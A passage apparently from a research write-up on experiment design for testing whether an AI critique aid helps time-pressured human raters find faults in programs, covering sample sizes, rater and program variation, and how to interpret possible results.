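Most researchers would ask each rater for several judgments, which are not independent because some raters are better than others. The correction is the same as for raters who share working conditions. If each rater judges 20 programs and the correlation between one rater's judgments is 0.1, the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, times as many judgments. Each group then needs about 1,950 judgments from 98 raters, or about 390 raters across all groups.

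About 120 raters would be enough if each judged ten programs with the aid and ten without, since a good rater would then raise both averages equally. This assumes that the aid helps everyone by the same amount and that its effects don't carry over. A critique that mentions empty lists may remind a rater to check for them on the next program. That would improve the unaided judgments and hide some of the critique's benefit, so separate groups are safer for testing critiques.

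The experiment also needs many programs. Gaviria and Corredor checked their sample size with a simulation that allowed for differences between topics as well as between students. Suppose the true offset averages 10 points but varies between programs with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even with unlimited raters, the experiment would need at least 32 programs for an 80% chance of showing that the offset extends to similar programs. A study with five carefully chosen programs could show only that the aid works on those five.

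### Reading the results

The most encouraging result would be that the aid makes hurried raters more accurate and also leads them to consider more of the relevant faults. Suppose 60% of unhurried raters think of the fault a program has, but only 30% of hurried raters do, and the aid raises that 30% to 55%. If most of the gain in accuracy comes from programs where the aid led raters to think of the real fault, the aid probably works by restoring possibilities they had missed because they were hurried. Something else explains the gain if it is just as large on the other programs.

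Accuracy may instead recover even though raters consider no more faults than before. The most likely reason is that raters are deferring to the aid, in which case their accuracy will fall sharply on programs where the aid is wrong. The other possibility is that the aid helped them test the faults they already had in mind more quickly, for example by supplying a test they could run. Their accuracy would then fall much less when the aid was wrong, because they would still be deciding for themselves.

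The aid may also lead people to consider more faults without making them more accurate. They may have had no time to test for those faults, or they may have run the right test and misread the result. Researchers can use the log of tests to tell these explanations apart. More time would help mainly with the first problem, and clearer test output with the second. Liu found a similar gap in data on logical reasoning, where a tutorial made people better at assessing their own performance but did not change how well they did when the AI's advice was wrong.

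An offset close to zero is harder to interpret. With 670 independent judgments per group, the 95% interval extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 2 points is therefore compatible with an aid that recovers 9 of the 15 points lost under time pressure, and with one that adds 5 points to the loss.
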